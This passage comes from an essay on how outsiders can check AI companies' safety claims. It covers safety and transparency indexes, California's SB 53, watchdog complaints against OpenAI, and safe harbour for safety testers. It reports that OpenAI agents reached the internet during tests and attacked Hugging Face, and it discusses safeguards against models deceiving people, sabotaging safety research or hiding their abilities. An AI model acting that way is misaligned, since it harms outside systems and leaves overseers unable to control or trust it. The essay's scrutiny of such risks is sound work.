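| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but the cut-offs behind the other companies' grades imply the C in its table.

The index is most useful on matters that readers can check themselves. Four of the nine companies had published no safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause if their models came close to certain danger levels, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did. Anyone can confirm such changes by comparing the old and new versions. Journalists can also explain them to people who won't read the documents, and WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments,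 study finds* (2026) led with these changes.

The survey added some unpublished information. For instance, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

Still, the grades partly reward cooperation. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but reviewers can also give credit only for precautions they know about. Answering the survey is also one of the indicators. Another is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could be very open about its models and still lose credit under "information sharing" for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

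### What the graders could not see

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also cannot always tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. It did not try to grade how much companies invest in protecting their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this.

OpenAI's grade for risk assessment shows how much the reviewers could miss. They ranked the company first in this domain, partly because it tested for a broad range of dangers. About a week before the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI staff had noticed agents reaching the internet during tests. The company disclosed this only in August, so the reviewers could not have found it however carefully they read. The index came out on 7 July, and the agents began their attack on Hugging Face four days later.

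The lack of information makes comparisons with Chinese companies especially difficult. Some reviewers found almost nothing to evaluate about whistleblowing at DeepSeek and Z.ai, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there. The absence of reports could mean that employees are content or afraid to speak. The institute sensibly gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law to help them interpret such gaps, but the summary cannot supply the missing information.

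### Grading companies on disclosure alone

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what each discloses about its main model. It does not try to judge safety. 34 indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use. The researchers asked companies to submit transparency reports and gathered the information themselves for six of them. AI agents helped with the search, and people checked what they found.

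Companies scored an average of 40.69 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, cautions that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators, so some of the fall may reflect different questions. But some of it is real, since AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

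A developer's transparency score, such as IBM's 95 or xAI's 14, does not show whether its models are safe. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) makes the similar point that a model can perform well even if its developer discloses little about it.

The most worrying finding for anyone who wants to check safety claims is that companies usually publish their evaluation results but often leave out the instructions and code others would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the answers can get a high score without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

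The transparency index has also changed what developers publish. Its researchers worked from public information in 2023, but in 2024 they asked companies for reports and spent months discussing them with employees. Every company they assessed in both years disclosed new information, on an average of 16.6 indicators. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training.

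Disclosure improved, though safety may not have, and much of the improvement did not last. Meta's score on the index fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. Fung, Graham and Weil would probably have predicted this, since few customers choose a model for its developer's openness.

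### What SB 53 makes developers publish

California's law replaces some of this voluntary disclosure with legal duties. The strictest duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* summarises the main requirements, some of which produce information the public never sees.

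| Duty under SB 53 | Who receives the information |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, and follow it | Everyone |
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Everyone |
| Report critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Assess catastrophic risks from using models inside the company | The same office, in summary |
| Protect employees who report serious dangers | Employees, who must learn of their rights |

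The law defines catastrophic risk much as the FRONTIER Act does. In the transparency report, a developer must summarise its assessment of such risks and state how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must describe and justify what they removed. They may not make misleading statements about whether they comply. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

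Since incident reports go to the state, the public may learn of an incident only if the company or a victim announces it. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of the reports without naming the companies, so an outsider could learn that incidents were becoming more common but not which developers were involved.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety laws (Chen, 2026). OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get around other organisations' security. Such monitoring would have been useful before the Hugging Face attack. But an expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors, much as Stigler's theory would suggest. As Diario TI describes them, OpenAI's proposals mostly concern what developers must do rather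 than what they must publish.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but could not rule it out.

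Within days, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides. The watchdog said that the framework required safeguards to stop models with High cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release.

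OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests and that internal experts had confirmed the result. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the system card.

The Midas Project could learn from documents alone how OpenAI had rated the model, what OpenAI had promised for that rating, and that the system card did not describe the safeguards. OpenAI's reply confirmed that it did not think the safeguards were needed. The critics seem to have the better argument about the promise's wording. OpenAI clarified the promise in the same document that it used to release the model, and Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the original did not look ambiguous to him. Courts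 often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, though a judge might not treat a safety framework in the same way.

Outsiders could not settle whether the model had long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently, which is a reason for doubt but not proof. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and staff judgements, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The public could judge whether OpenAI's conclusion was convenient for the company, but only an assessor with access to the model and the internal discussions could have judged whether it was reasonable.

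The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. That is normal for prosecutors, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether anyone with legal powers has taken up their complaint.

### A simpler accusation in September

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework. It commits the company to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each kind should receive a level from one to three, which determines the safeguards.

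The Midas Project looked for these levels but could not find them. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported its complaint in September. The complaint covers the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. OpenAI said it complied with the law. It had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the basis of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices fit with regulation. The Midas Project answered that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment of loss of control, the danger that the summer's incidents had made most pressing.

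This complaint is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because it does not depend on what a model can do. A reader needs only the framework and three system cards. From these, the reader can tell that OpenAI did not publish the levels, but not whether its staff assigned them privately.

Outsiders have also applied OpenAI's rules to its incidents. In July, Fortune (2026) asked experts whether the models that attacked Hugging Face had reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, both thought the models appeared to have reached it. OpenAI later gave that rating to Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company also began rewriting the framework in August. The critics may have contributed to both decisions, but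 the attack and Astra's hacking abilities are enough to explain them.

Disputes like these could make future frameworks vaguer. Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking a specific promise but has considerable freedom over how specific its promises are. Johnston himself said the law requires little more than that a company choose a safety plan and be honest about it. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to replace "we will" with "we may consider". Reviewers for the AI Safety Index already complain that frameworks rarely contain measurable thresholds. Legislators could prevent such vagueness by specifying some minimum commitments, which outsiders could then check.

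### Testing a model without permission

Once a model is public, outsiders can test it themselves instead of relying on documents. But testing for dangerous behaviour may require breaking the terms of service, for example by trying to trick the model into explaining how to make a weapon. The company may be unable to tell a researcher from an attacker, and could close the researcher's account or sue.

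In March 2024, more than 100 researchers and other experts signed an open letter that asked AI companies for a "safe harbour" for people who do safety research in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Companies would promise not to take legal action against these people or suspend their accounts. The promise about accounts matters because losing an account can end a project even if nobody goes to court.

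In the United States, good-faith researchers' protection from legal action still depends largely on each company's policy. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for their research, partly because the main obstacles came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from the copyright rule. The 2025 transparency index has an indicator for whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against such researchers. Under the indicator's definition, a company could apparently earn the point with a clear policy that offered little protection.

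Some developers instead run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Meta's programme covers some catastrophic risks, according to the AI Safety Index. Bounties are useful, but the company decides which flaws count, while a researcher with a safe harbour could choose what to investigate.

Access to a finished model does not help anyone check how the company trained it. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises another Stanford report, says that developers rarely release their training code and often limit how people can use their models.

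Researchers can run models with downloadable weights on their own computers, remove the safeguards and repeat a test as often as they like, without fear of losing an account. Outsiders can therefore examine DeepSeek's downloadable models more thoroughly than Anthropic's models, even though DeepSeek received an F in the AI Safety Index and Anthropic came first. Both the grade and this access matter when judging DeepSeek, but a scorecard based mostly on company practices reflects the access poorly.

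### What openness costs

Downloadable weights also show the danger of openness, since a terrorist can remove the safeguards as easily as a researcher can. Kokotajlo does not want developers to publish the weights of their most powerful models. He accepts that even his more limited proposals would let some bad actors learn things sooner.

He used to oppose openness because he thought news of progress would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will probably use spies to learn what is happening. He notes that the Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

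The comparison is less convincing for rival companies and small groups, which lack an intelligence service like the Soviet Union's. A competitor might save months by learning which training method worked. Kokotajlo replies that a safety case reveals little of this kind. That is true of some safety cases, but one that explained why a model could not yet automate research might have to describe the obstacles.

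The security risk of disclosure depends heavily on what a developer publishes. The date and effects of an incident, the names of outside evaluators and the threshold for a new safeguard are of little use to an attacker, but a list of prompts that defeat a safeguard against biological weapons could be very useful. Developers should therefore have to publish low-risk information promptly and should give high-risk information only to regulators and trusted assessors. An assessor can check whether a company has classified information correctly, as METR did with Anthropic's redactions.

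Openness can also harm a company. OpenAI's disclosures after the Hugging Face attack led to hostile headlines and demands from fifteen states. A developer that never looked for misbehaving agents would have had nothing to disclose. A legal duty to report incidents helps only if developers must also look for them. This is a good reason to support OpenAI's proposal on monitoring, whatever the company's motives.

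### Which questions need someone inside

Public documents are enough for some questions, but others require access to a company's models, records or staff.

| Question | Is published information enough? | What else an assessor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Has the company weakened its safety promises? | Yes, if old versions remain available | Nothing |
| Did it publish what it promised to publish? | Yes | Nothing |
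| Does its safety argument follow from the evidence it cites? | Often | The evidence behind any redactions |
| What can a released model do? | Partly, through independent tests | Versions without safeguards, and permission to test them |
| Is the company's evidence true and complete? | No | Internal records and private interviews |
| What are unreleased models doing inside the company? | No | Access to those models and their logs |
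| Did staff follow the safety framework? | Rarely | Records of decisions, and the people who made them |

Outsiders who can follow an argument may still reach the wrong conclusion because they lack some of the evidence. For example, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's low estimate of automated research risk if it had seen only the published report. Readers of public reports may therefore be too alarmed as well as too trusting.

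Published information can save a small regulator a lot of work by giving it specific questions to ask, so that it doesn't have to search a whole company for problems. The Midas Project found such questions by comparing a few documents. California's attorney general could request the tests behind OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and hire an assessor to judge them. Officials could also ask whether OpenAI had assigned the missing risk levels to its later models.
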